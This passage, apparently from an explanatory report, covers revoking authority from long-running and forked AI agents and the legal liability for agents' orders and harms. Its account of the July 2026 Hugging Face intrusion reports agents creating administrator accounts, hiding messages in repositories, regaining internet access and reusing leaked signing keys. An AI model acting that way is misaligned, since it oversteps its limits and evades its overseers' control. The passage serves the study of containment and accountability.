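Work can also leave the operator's machines before the operator stops the agent. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a task that has queued a message and made a reservation with an outside provider. The operator then cancels the task, revokes its token and sees the process exit. The message is still in the queue, and another worker can turn the reservation into a purchase.

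Their protocol first blocks new permissions under the old authority. Each provider then installs a barrier against actions that rely on that authority, and the operator accounts for messages in transit between providers. If a provider can't supply the evidence, the result is "indeterminate", however long the operator has waited. In their tests, a late action got through in two runs that used only cancellation and in one that withdrew the authority without barriers. The late action failed in both runs that combined withdrawal with barriers. Alice's company should therefore stop 7a and also ask the supplier to hold any open orders.

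### Why a revoked token can leave others working

When the company revokes an access token, its authorisation server records that the token is no longer valid. The kind of token determines how soon the supplier finds out. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, distinguish tokens that a service looks up at the authorisation server from self-contained tokens that it can check alone. A looked-up token stops working at the next request. A self-contained token, like the signed ones in Alice's case, works until it expires, unless the server has another way to notify the service.

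Tokens further down the chain may outlive the one they came from. A program can hold a refresh token, which it uses to get new access tokens. If a server revokes the refresh token, Lodderstedt and colleagues say it should also invalidate the access tokens based on the same grant, provided it supports revoking them. Token exchange has no such rule. According to Jones and colleagues, an exchange creates no tight link between the token that goes in and the one that comes out. Each system decides whether revoking the first affects the second. Alice's company could therefore see this:

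```
10:00  7a exchanges 7's token for its own, which expires at 10:05
10:01  the company revokes 7's token
10:02  7a places an order, and the supplier accepts it
10:05  7a's token expires
```

If 7a exchanged its token again at 10:04, the new token could stay valid after 10:05 unless the server checked where the old one had come from.

The simplest way to shorten the gap is to make tokens expire quickly. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests about five minutes, after which an agent must ask for a new token and the server can refuse. For 21 agents running continuously, that means 252 renewals an hour. Under the rate limit in the earlier example, 7a could still get 20 + 2 × 300 = 620 requests through in five minutes. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes credentials that permit only a fixed number of operations,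 which limits the damage however late the revocation arrives.

Tokens can last longer if services also check a downloaded revocation list, though the list may be out of date. With Asor's signed chains, the supplier sees every token in the chain and can refuse agent 7a's token when agent 7's is on the list. A service can also use live queries to trace each token back to its parent. This lets the company cut off any branch of the tree, but each extra generation lengthens the wait.

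An issuer can also signal a revocation as soon as it happens, and the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is a standard way to do this. In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), the program that guards an agent's keys subscribes to these signals and destroys the keys if the company's login system withdraws the agent's access. A supplier that hasn't subscribed may still accept the agent's tokens if it can check them without contacting the issuer.

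Revocation can be faster still if agents stop unless they regularly receive permission to continue. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test in which 16 processes depended on signatures from one hardware key. After someone detached the key, all 16 died, the first within 293 milliseconds. Sharing the key also caused an unnecessary shutdown in an earlier version. Sixteen agents tried to use the key at once, its responses got lost, and all 16 halted although the key was working.

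### Cascades that stop too many agents or too few

A cascade revokes everything that descends from a faulty agent. *xChk* (2026) describes a production system in which deleting a parent agent also revokes its descendants and their API keys. This is simple if every agent has one parent, but *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) points out that some have several.

Suppose Alice's orchestrator and a colleague's orchestrator both delegate to one price-checking agent, and the company withdraws the delegation from Alice's. If the withdrawal cascaded to every agent below Alice's orchestrator, it would stop the price checker in the middle of the colleague's task. Now suppose Alice's orchestrator had also delegated through the price checker to an agent at an outside firm, and the colleague later withdrew too. A cascade limited to agents in the company's own register would miss the outside agent.

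The rule in *VERA* is to revoke only the agents that lose their last valid path from a trusted source:

```
agents to revoke = agents reachable before − agents reachable after
```

In a replay of 500 LangGraph workflow runs, this rule preserved shared agents in all 320 cases where a tree cascade would have revoked them even though they had another source of authority. The company must apply the rule to all withdrawn delegations together. If both orchestrators withdraw their delegations and the software checks each withdrawal separately, it finds each time that the other delegation still supports the price checker, so it revokes nothing.

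An agent may be unsafe to run even if it still has permission. If the price checker has read a malicious web page, the colleague's delegation does not justify keeping it running. Liu and colleagues accept that revoking a whole agent can be right in other situations, such as when a key is stolen.

For forks, a stricter rule seems better. Under *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, revoking an ancestor disqualifies every descendant that depends on its authority, including one that was offline at the time. A descendant needs a new grant from an independent source to continue, and restoring an old saved copy doesn't restore its permissions. Revoking descendants this way still depends on accurate records of descent. Liu and Yu warn that a forged chain can obstruct revocation as well as misdirect blame.

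### Matching the sanction to the fault

| Where the fault lies | Suitable sanction | What goes wrong with a different one |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's context, such as a malicious page it read | Stop the agent and any forks that have the page in their context | Revoking the shared key stops healthy agents, and the bad context can resume under a new key |
| The shared credential, such as a key that a thief has copied | Revoke the key and everything issued from it | Stopping 7a leaves the thief with access |
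| The operator's set-up, such as a missing spending limit | Suspend the account until the operator fixes it | New agents start with the same problem |
| The weights | Withdraw the model and any descendants with the fault | Every replacement instance has the fault too |

It can be hard to tell whether a fault comes from an agent's set-up or its weights, because behaviour depends on both. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how readily models compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Their tendency to do so could fall more than 100-fold when OpenAI used ChatGPT's production software and instructions. In the actual incident, some agents read the message board and refused to take part. Copies with the same weights may therefore behave differently, so when one shows a fault, a company needs to estimate how likely the others are to have it.

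As an illustration, it could suspend a sibling copy, meaning another agent from the same source, if:

```
p × h > c
```

Here p is the chance that the sibling has the fault, h is the harm it would then do during the investigation, and c is the value of the lawful work it would otherwise do in that time. Suppose the investigation takes a day, a faulty agent would place another order for 40,000 euros, and a day's lawful work by one sub-agent is worth 200 euros.

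| Diagnosis | Sub-agents | p | p × h for each | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 read a malicious page before the fork | 7 | 100% | 40,000 euros | Suspend |
| 7 read a malicious page before the fork | The other 19 | 0.1% | 40 euros | Keep running |
| The model misreads quantities in the supplier's new catalogue | All 20 | 50% | 20,000 euros | Suspend |

If the first diagnosis is right, suspending sub-agent 7 costs 200 euros of lawful work. Suspending the other 19 as well would cost another 3,800 euros and avoid an expected loss of 760 euros. If the second diagnosis is right, suspending all 20 costs 4,000 euros and avoids an expected loss of 400,000 euros.

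The company should suspend a sibling when p exceeds c/h, which is 0.5% with these numbers. If the supplier refuses orders above 5,000 euros and each faulty agent would place only one order, the threshold rises to 4%. Requiring Alice to approve each order could reduce the possible harm further and let most of the work continue, so it may be better than suspension.

The test is weakest in the first hour, when the company most needs it, because p is then mostly a guess. It also ignores how the risks are connected. A fault in the weights may affect all the copies or none, so the second diagnosis could mean an even chance of losing 800,000 euros. A company that couldn't survive such a loss should suspend its agents at a lower p than the formula gives.

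OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### What OpenAI stopped in July 2026

During the events around the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI began with credentials and ended with a family of models. It could have stopped the evaluation earlier. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious network activity, and staff linked it to ExploitGym and the improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the run. OpenAI gives these dates for what followed:

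| Date in July (UTC) | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 5 | Took the compromised package service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 | Resumed its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 19 | Began stopping active ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after an alert |
| 20 | Removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages and blocked new ExploitGym runs |
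| By 23 | Reported all workloads using the research model's family shut down and locked the weights |
| 25 | Stopped all training and inference (running the model) for the research model and its derivatives |
| 29 | Shut down another checkpoint, or saved version, from the same family |

The measures of 5 July addressed the agents' access but did not change their tendency to look for ways around restrictions. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, soon after the evaluations resumed.

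Later agents could also use stolen credentials. On 19 July, agents running a different research model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a cache and used it to create a new administrator token. Withdrawing only the first model wouldn't have stopped this, because any agent that found the key could use it.

OpenAI found the last checkpoint six days after reporting that the family was shut down, even though all these models were on its own systems. Finding descendants would be much harder if other companies had copied the weights and trained their own versions. In an update to its July statement, OpenAI (2026) said that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted researchers' access to it.

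GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, remained on sale. The 100-fold reduction under ChatGPT's set-up is some reason to treat the commercial service differently from the evaluation, though OpenAI ran that test itself.

In August, the restrictions extended beyond the research model's descendants. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning runs on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that many research workloads involving cybersecurity or Astra, its next model, remained paused until they could meet a tougher security standard. OpenAI based these pauses partly on what Astra might be able to do, so a model could be restricted even if it had taken no part in the attack.

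### One driving system in many cars

Robotaxi companies also run many copies of one system. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck a few minutes apart while a tow truck was pulling it at an unusual angle. Both cars had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. Waymo updated its software and in February 2024 announced a recall covering 444 vehicles. Under the test, p was close to 1 because the cars shared the software, but h was small because few cars would meet a truck being towed that way. Waymo could correct the fault without taking the whole fleet off the road for months.

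California imposed a broader sanction on Cruise. In October 2023, one of its driverless cars in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged the pedestrian about six metres while pulling over. On 24 October, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. It cited the safety of the cars and Cruise's misrepresentation of safety information. A software update could address only the first problem. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver, so some work could continue with less risk of harm.

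California has since added a process through which one car's alleged traffic violation can lead to action against the manufacturer's permit. Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), in effect since 1 July, a police officer who sees an alleged violation can issue a notice to the manufacturer. The manufacturer must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks the driving as dangerous. If it misses the deadline, the DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke its permit. The department will also investigate after a notice and may take the same steps if the manufacturer can't fix the problem, according to a DMV statement that The Washington Times (2026) quoted and credited to another news outlet.

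The notice concerns one car's behaviour but goes to the company that can change all the cars. A similar report could help with hosted AI models. If Alice's supplier and other companies' suppliers all reported the same kind of bad order to the model's developer, the developer would have reason to suspect the weights rather than one company's set-up. This would work less well for open-weight models, because a developer can't track and replace downloaded copies the way a robotaxi company can track and update its cars.

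## When an automated act binds a person or company

Stopping 7a doesn't cancel its order. If the supplier ships 40,000 euros' worth of shelving and sends a bill, Alice's company has to find out whether it has a contract, even though nobody there approved the purchase. Courts usually judge agreement by what the parties said and did, so an order can bind a company that never wanted it. When software places the order, somebody first has to show that the order was the company's act.

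### What the statutes cover

Every US state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action, or respond to electronic records, without an individual's review. Both 7a and the supplier's ordering service fit this definition. Under the Delaware Code's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or saw the terms.

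The act's attribution rule is less specific. An electronic record is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person", which any evidence can show, including how well a security procedure identifies the sender. The rule doesn't specify when a program's act counts as a person's. Under the official comments, an electronic agent is a tool, and whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results. One example is a carmaker's computer that orders parts from a supplier's computer within set limits. The drafters assumed that programs would follow preset instructions, but they expected that AI might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

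The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also protects contracts that electronic agents make, but only if the agent's action is "legally attributable" to the person the contract would bind, according to a passage quoted by the company TinyFish.

Article 12 of the UN's 2005 convention on electronic communications in international contracts covers contracts made between a program and a person or between two programs. Nobody can challenge such a contract solely because no human reviewed it or the steps that led to it. The article has no rule for attributing a program's message to a particular person or company.

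The Model Law on Automated Contracting includes a rule for attributing an automated system's actions to a person. UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, adopted it in July 2024 as a text for countries to copy into their own legislation, and later published it with an official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attribution. Otherwise, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". According to the guide, this is the person with the strongest link to the action, taking into account who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefits. That person doesn't need to know about each step, and an unexpected result doesn't by itself prevent attribution.

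Article 7 links an action to a person rather than to the machine, but it isn't meant to establish which person sent a message. If Alice's company says that a thief used its key, the supplier needs other law and evidence to answer that claim.

Article 8, which is optional, deals with unexpected actions. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the supplier can't rely on an order that the company could not reasonably have expected if the supplier knew, or should have known, that the company didn't expect it. The article covers programming errors, interference by outsiders, and surprising results from systems that work as designed.

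Adoption of the international texts is uneven. The September status overview from UNCITRAL (2026) lists about 20 parties to the 2005 convention, including Singapore, Russia and the Philippines, but not the United States, the United Kingdom or any EU member. The overview doesn't cover the 2024 Model Law. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a newer text meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt UNCITRAL's recent model laws, including the one on automated contracting. Mauritius, a Commonwealth member, legislated in May 2026 but stayed closer to the 2005 convention. *The Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026* (Parliament of Mauritius, 2026) protects contracts that nobody reviewed, has no rule on attributing them, and leaves its start date to a later proclamation.

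### The agent as a tool

If an AI agent is a tool, its user is responsible for what it does, as with a vending machine. This theory is the simplest for the supplier, which doesn't have to know how many agents the company runs or which one placed the order. The company can't avoid the contract by blaming agent 7a, because a tool can't be a party to one.

In *A Warning on Agentic AI*, Mik (2026) reviews a defence of this view by Deborah DeMott, who was responsible for the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law. DeMott regards agentic AI as an instrument that a developer creates and a user deploys, not as the legal agent of either. The software's legal status doesn't depend on how independently it works.

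The best-known decision is *Moffatt v Air Canada*. In 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which excluded claims after travel. Air Canada refused to pay. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument in February 2024. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the website, found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's information accurate, and awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

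The case is well known but has limited value as a precedent. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. It decided a claim for negligent misrepresentation and didn't rule on whether a chatbot could conclude a contract. Nobody doubted that the chatbot was Air Canada's, so the tribunal didn't have to trace responsibility through a chain of agents. California has moved in the same direction as the tribunal, with a statute that, according to Baker McKenzie's *Legal accountability for AI agents* (2026), now prevents defendants from arguing that an AI caused a harm autonomously.

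The tool theory is hard to apply when a sub-agent starts another agent outside the company. Suppose again that sub-agent 7 runs at an outside purchasing firm, and that it forks there to create 7a. The firm deploys 7a and controls its settings, but Alice's company would receive the shelving. Some factors in UNCITRAL's guide then favor treating the firm as the user, while others favor Alice's company.

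Ordinary agency law can often resolve this, because the purchasing firm is a legal person and can be the company's agent, with 7a as the firm's tool. The guide accepts that a person may use a system on somebody else's behalf. A US court took a comparable step in *Mobley v Workday* (2024). *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that the court allowed a claim that a company selling AI screening of job applicants had acted as an employer's agent.

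### The agent as something like an employee

A human buyer can bind an employer through actual authority, which comes from what the employer told the buyer, or through apparent authority, which comes from what the employer led the seller to believe, for example by giving the buyer the title of purchasing manager. A buyer with apparent authority may therefore bind the employer to a 40,000-euro order despite a 5,000-euro limit that the seller doesn't know about.

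The main attraction of agency law for AI agents is that courts have long used it to deal with agents that exceed their authority, a case the tool theory has no natural place for. It enforces limits on an agent's authority only against sellers who know about them. Kolt (2026) uses agency law to identify problems that AI agents share with human ones, such as how much discretion to give them and whether they are loyal. But Kolt warns that the usual remedies, including monitoring and enforcement, may not work for agents that make decisions people can't interpret and act at great speed and scale. Desai and Riedl (2026) are more optimistic. They think software design can address several of agency law's concerns, arguably better than the law disciplines a human agent.

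AI agents don't meet the legal definition of an agent, however, because agency is a consensual relationship between two persons in which the agent owes duties to the principal and can be liable for losses. DeMott thinks apparent authority could still help hold companies responsible when they present software to others as able to act for them. Mik doubts this, because the other party must believe that it is dealing with an agent and a separate principal. A shopper on Amazon's website probably doesn't distinguish the company from its bot. If two AI agents trade in the background, there may be no human to form a belief.

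Forks make both kinds of authority harder to establish. A human agent generally needs the principal's permission to appoint a sub-agent, and the law then treats each link in the chain as a relationship between a principal and an agent. Nobody at Alice's company gave 7 permission to appoint 7a, unless the company set up its agents to start copies. The supplier didn't know 7a existed, so it had no belief about 7a's authority. It could only have believed that whoever used the key had authority to order.

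*AI Agents are not ready* points out that trainers, hosts, developers, tool providers and users all shape an AI agent's behaviour, so it has no single party to be loyal to. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, argues that agency law lacks adequate tools for this but that lawyers should adapt it rather than abandon it. A bill by the US senator Mark Warner would borrow one part of agency law directly. It would make consumers' agents behave like fiduciaries, required to put the user's interests first, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026). Warner published a draft in June 2026 and has since introduced the bill in the Senate, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

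### Whoever controls the key

A third theory attributes an order to the party whose credential the sender used. Its advantage is that the supplier can check a credential before shipping anything, but can't check the company's internal instructions. The theory also puts the risk on the party that can reduce it, since Alice's company can protect its key and decide which programs may use it, and the supplier can't.

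Article 13 of UNCITRAL's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce lets a recipient, in some circumstances, treat a message as the apparent sender's even if an unauthorised person sent it. This applies, for example, if the recipient properly applied a checking procedure that the apparent sender had agreed to, or if the person who sent the message got access to the apparent sender's method of identification through a relationship with the apparent sender, as an employee might. UNCITRAL counts 88 states with legislation based on or influenced by the Model Law, though not all of them copied Article 13.

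US law is more cautious. According to the official comments on the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, a security procedure is one way of proving who sent a record and creates no legal presumption. Someone can also use a private key just to gain access, without intending to sign anything. An API key is an even weaker sign of intention, because software attaches it to every request, including requests that only check a price. Blycha and colleagues argue more broadly that current protocols can show that an agent had technical authorisation, but not under what legal authority it acted or whether that authority was valid.

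When a sub-agent starts another agent, the credential theory attributes too many acts to the company. Under this theory, any agent that uses a copy of the company's key binds the company, even if the agent is a fork that the company doesn't know about. Giving each agent its own key would help only until a fork copied one of those keys.

### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

Even if the order is the company's act, the company may escape the contract if the supplier knew the order was a mistake. When programs make a contract, it is unclear whose knowledge matters. Singapore's Court of Appeal addressed this question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020).

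The trading firm B2C2 used a program to buy and sell on a cryptocurrency exchange run by Quoine. If the program detected too few orders on the exchange, it was set to offer ether for sale at 10 bitcoin each. On 19 April 2017, after an oversight by Quoine, the exchange stopped receiving outside prices and most orders disappeared. Quoine's software then automatically closed the positions of two customers who had traded with borrowed funds. To do so, it bought about 309 ether from B2C2 at 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

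Quoine argued that the trades were void because the two customers had bought by mistake and B2C2 knew, or should have known, that nobody would willingly pay such a price. The court looked at what B2C2's programmer knew from writing the program until the trades, because the programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. The programmer had not set the fallback price knowing that only a mistaken buyer would accept it. The majority also found that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of their contracts. The court held by four to one that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2, under which completed trades were irreversible.

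In dissent, Jonathan Mance thought the law should allow trades to be reversed when any reasonable trader who learned of them would immediately have recognised a fundamental mistake. This approach seems easier to apply to AI agents, because it doesn't require finding the person who chose the price.

It isn't obvious how to apply the majority's method to 7a, because no programmer wrote a rule that led to a 40,000-euro order, and two copies with the same context may act differently. A court could look to Alice, who described the task, or to the engineer who set up the orchestrator, but neither chose the order the way B2C2's programmer chose 10 bitcoin. The trial judge in *Quoine* expressly left more autonomous AI for later cases, and courts outside Singapore don't have to follow the ruling. UNCITRAL considered a rule for inferring a party's state of mind from how its system was designed and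 put into operation, but left the matter to judges.

Agency law offers another answer, since it generally treats a principal as knowing what its agent knows. DeMott thinks such a rule could simplify litigation over AI agents. Mik advises caution, partly because it is technically difficult to extract what a model "knows" from its weights. This is less of a problem for anything in an agent's context, which the operator can store. If the supplier's ordering agent wrote "this looks like an error" before accepting the order, that sentence would be useful evidence whichever theory a court preferred.

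### Is Alice's company bound?

The answer depends on the contract's terms and on which country's law governs the contract. The table gives the most likely result under each theory.

| Does the order bind Alice's company if... | Tool of its user | Agency by analogy | Control of the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7a used the shared key and the supplier knew of no limit? | Yes | Yes, if the company's conduct made the order look authorised | Yes |
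| The supplier had seen a limit of 5,000 euros? | Yes, unless a rule on mistakes or unexpected actions applies | No | Yes, unless the credential itself contains the limit |
| A thief used the key? | No | No, unless the company led the supplier to trust the thief | Yes |
| 7a ran at a purchasing firm and used the firm's key? | Unclear | Yes, if the firm had authority to place the order | No, the order binds the firm |

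The theories agree about the original order, described in the first row. The company chose to run the orchestrator, gave its agents access to the key and would receive the goods. A court would probably hold the company to the contract without asking which of the 21 agents placed the order.

The fact that 7a shared a key with the others therefore matters mainly as evidence. If the company has no logs of what its own agents did, it will struggle to support a claim that a thief placed the order. The supply contract may settle the question in advance by treating every order placed under the key as the customer's, in which case the company could have to pay even for a thief's order.

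The company probably isn't released from the order just because 7a exceeded Alice's instructions, since the supplier couldn't see them. The result could be different if 7a had presented a signed delegation chain with a limit of 5,000 euros. Even if the supplier's software ignored that limit, the supplier would struggle to argue that it reasonably believed the order was authorised.

Where a country has adopted Article 8, the company's best argument is that the supplier had reason to know the order was unexpected. If the company's agents usually order goods for about 1,000 euros, an order for 40,000 stands out, though the company might be opening a second warehouse. An order for 4,000 shelves from a company with room for 40 would be much stronger evidence. The company must also show that it couldn't reasonably have expected the order, which may be harder. Discussing negligence, Blycha and colleagues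 argue that published incidents have made it foreseeable that agents will exceed their instructions. A supplier could make a similar argument here, especially against a company that set no spending limit.

Ordinary rules on mistake would help the company only in some cases. If 7a meant to order 40 shelves but entered 40 pallets, the company could argue that it was mistaken about the quantity and that the supplier must have noticed. If 7a decided that the warehouse needed 40,000 euros' worth of shelving, it made a poor decision but no mistake about the terms.

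If Alice had placed the order herself, she might have been able to undo it. Under Delaware's statute, an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent can undo it if the system gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must report the error promptly, take reasonable steps to return the goods and not have benefited from them. The Mauritian act has a similar rule for natural persons. An AI agent is neither an individual nor a natural person, so the company can't use either rule to undo 7a's order. It should still notify the supplier at once and leave the shelving in its boxes, because a court could treat using the goods as approval of the order.

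## Who pays for harm when the responsible copy cannot be singled out

Suppose one of the 21 restocking agents mistakes some of the supplier's customer files for duplicates of its own order and deletes them. The supplier spends 60,000 euros rebuilding its database. Bob, a private customer, permanently loses the only photographs of his old house, which he had uploaded to plan some shelving. The supplier's log shows the shared key, and Alice's company has no record of which agent deleted the files.

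The supplier may have a claim under its contract with the company. Bob has no contract, so he would have to sue in tort, the part of the law that compensates people for harm whether or not they had a contract. Because the agent owns nothing, he needs a person or company that has to pay. How much it matters that the agent can't be identified depends on the kind of claim.

### Careless decisions by the operator

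To win a negligence claim, the supplier must prove that Alice's company owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the loss. The failure can be a decision that people made before any agent started, such as letting 21 agents delete files without approval. Because that decision affected every copy, the supplier only has to prove causation by showing that an approval step would have stopped the deletion, whichever agent attempted it.

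Not knowing which agent deleted the files matters more if the supplier's complaint is about a single agent. If the company ignored a warning about agent 7, the supplier must show that agent 7, or a fork with the same fault, deleted the files, because stopping agent 7 would not have prevented a deletion by agent 12. A claimant without good records should therefore focus on the settings that all the copies shared.

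A company could be liable even if nobody could have predicted exactly what its agent would do. Blycha and colleagues argue that courts ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about, so an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk. Courts also weigh the burden of a precaution against the seriousness of the harm, and requiring confirmation before deletions adds little burden.

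The supplier can use the shared key to trace the deletion to a single company. Sharing the key may also have been careless, but this supports the supplier's claim less than it seems to, because separate keys would have shown which agent deleted the files without necessarily preventing the deletion. A court could also reduce the damages it awards the supplier because the supplier let one customer's key delete other customers' files. Many legal systems also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses.

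### Vicarious liability without an employee

An employer generally has to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. The victim must prove the wrong, the employment and the connection between them, but doesn't always have to identify the employee. In *Cassidy v Ministry of Health* (1951), a patient left an English hospital with a badly damaged hand. The Court of Appeal held the hospital liable without requiring the patient to show which member of staff had been negligent.

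This rule would help Bob. All 21 agents worked for the same company, and deleting a stranger's files would be careless if a human clerk did it. But software isn't a legal person and can't commit a tort, so there is no employee's wrong for the company to be liable for. A court would have to extend the rule to software by analogy. If it did, the company would have to pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution, which negligence law does not require.

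The analogy would help less if an outside purchasing firm ran the agent, because a business usually isn't liable for the torts of an independent contractor. Bob would then have to sue the firm or show that Alice's company had itself been careless.

### A defect in the shared model

Under strict product liability, the victim must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. Claimants have begun to use this doctrine against AI developers. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from a private suit in California, alleges defective design and failure to warn, and adds negligence claims in case the strict liability claims fail.

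If the fault is in the weights, it doesn't matter which copy deleted the files. An expert can give the same model similar tasks and tools and count how often it deletes something it shouldn't. This is stronger evidence than a victim of a faulty appliance usually has, because the appliance may have burned, while any copy of the model can still be tested.

But the copies share only some of the possible causes of the harm. If the agent deleted the files because it had read a malicious web page, the weights may be no worse than any other model's. Bob could still argue that the agent's outer software was defective because it let the agent follow instructions from a web page. The shared key identifies the customer but may not identify the developer, since the customer's 21 agents may run on models from several developers.

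### The EU directive that applies from 9 December 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and member states must have their national laws in force by 9 December. The 1985 directive still governs older products. The new directive's scope rule and definitions don't specify whether a new copy of an old model is a new product. If an agent started in 2027 runs on a model released in 2025 and causes harm, the parties may first have to argue about which directive applies.

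The new directive counts software as a product. A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, sells it under their own name or develops it for their own use. Alice's company could be a manufacturer if it built the restocking system itself. A business that substantially modifies somebody else's product outside the original manufacturer's control could also be a manufacturer, and fine-tuning a model might count as such a modification.

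Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, or loss of data not used professionally. Bob's photographs qualify, although whether he gets anything for their sentimental value depends on national law. The supplier can't recover its 60,000 euros this way. The directive also doesn't cover money that an agent simply loses, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out. On 13 October, JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who give an agent their bank credentials would bear such losses themselves.

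The directive's rules on evidence are the most useful part for someone who can't identify the agent. Once Bob has presented enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible, the defendant must disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. Bob could ask for the agents' logs, their contexts and the results of safety tests, though the court can protect trade secrets.

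The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence it should
- the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage
- an obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage

If the defect is established and the damage is typical of it, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, Bob only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

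These rules work less well when the records are gone. The duty to disclose covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and the directive doesn't require companies to keep logs of their agents. If 7a's context disappeared when its process ended, the company arguably has nothing to disclose and so hasn't breached the duty. Bob would have to rely on the rule for technically complex cases. He must also find out whose model was running before he can sue its developer.

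If several businesses are liable, Bob can collect the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide the cost among themselves. He can still recover the full amount if an outsider, such as the author of a malicious web page, also contributed to the harm. Terms of service can't exclude this liability. But a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A developer could use this defence when an unreleased research model does harm during a test, as in the Hugging Face intrusion. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is also exempt.

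### When the copies belong to different companies

If one company operates all the suspected agents, the victim can sue that company without identifying which agent caused the harm. Cases are harder when the suspects have different operators.

In *Summers v Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired their shotguns toward a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from. Each hunter was equally likely to have fired it, so the victim couldn't prove that either had more likely than not caused the injury. The California Supreme Court made each hunter prove that the shot wasn't his. Neither could, so each was liable for the whole loss.

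Suppose Alice's company and one other customer reach the supplier through a purchasing platform that uses a single key for both, and both let their agents delete files without approval. If a court followed *Summers*, each company would have to prove that its own agents hadn't deleted Bob's photographs. A company could do this only if it had recorded its agents' actions, so the rule would give operators a reason to keep the records that victims lack. But the rule applies only when both companies acted wrongfully. If the other customer had proper safeguards, an even chance that Alice's agents deleted the photographs would not be enough to hold her company liable.

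*Sindell v Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned DES, a drug that doctors had given to pregnant women. Judith Sindell developed a tumour after her mother took it, but couldn't find out which of about 200 manufacturers had made the pills. The same court wouldn't apply *Summers*, because the manufacturer responsible might not have been among the few she had sued. Instead, it held that if she sued companies with a substantial share of the market, each would pay in proportion to its share unless it proved that it couldn't have made the pills. In 1988 the court confirmed that no company has to cover another's share. Several other US states have rejected this approach.

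The closest AI equivalent is a faulty open-weight model that many companies host. Suppose the evidence shows which model deleted the supplier's files but not which host ran it, and the supplier sues five hosts that together handle 80% of the model's commercial traffic. A host with 30% of the traffic would pay 18,000 euros of the supplier's 60,000-euro loss, and the five hosts together would pay 48,000 euros.

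The comparison works for the weights, which are as interchangeable as the pills were, but it works badly for the agents. Every DES pill carried much the same risk, while one host may block dangerous tool calls that another allows. A host's share of the traffic is then a poor guide to its share of the harm, and careful hosts would pay for some of the harm caused by careless ones. The traffic figures also leave out people who run the model at home, and a criminal is more likely to be among them. Market-share liability therefore seems reasonable only where a fault in the weights causes harm at about the same rate everywhere.

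### Autonomy as a defence in California

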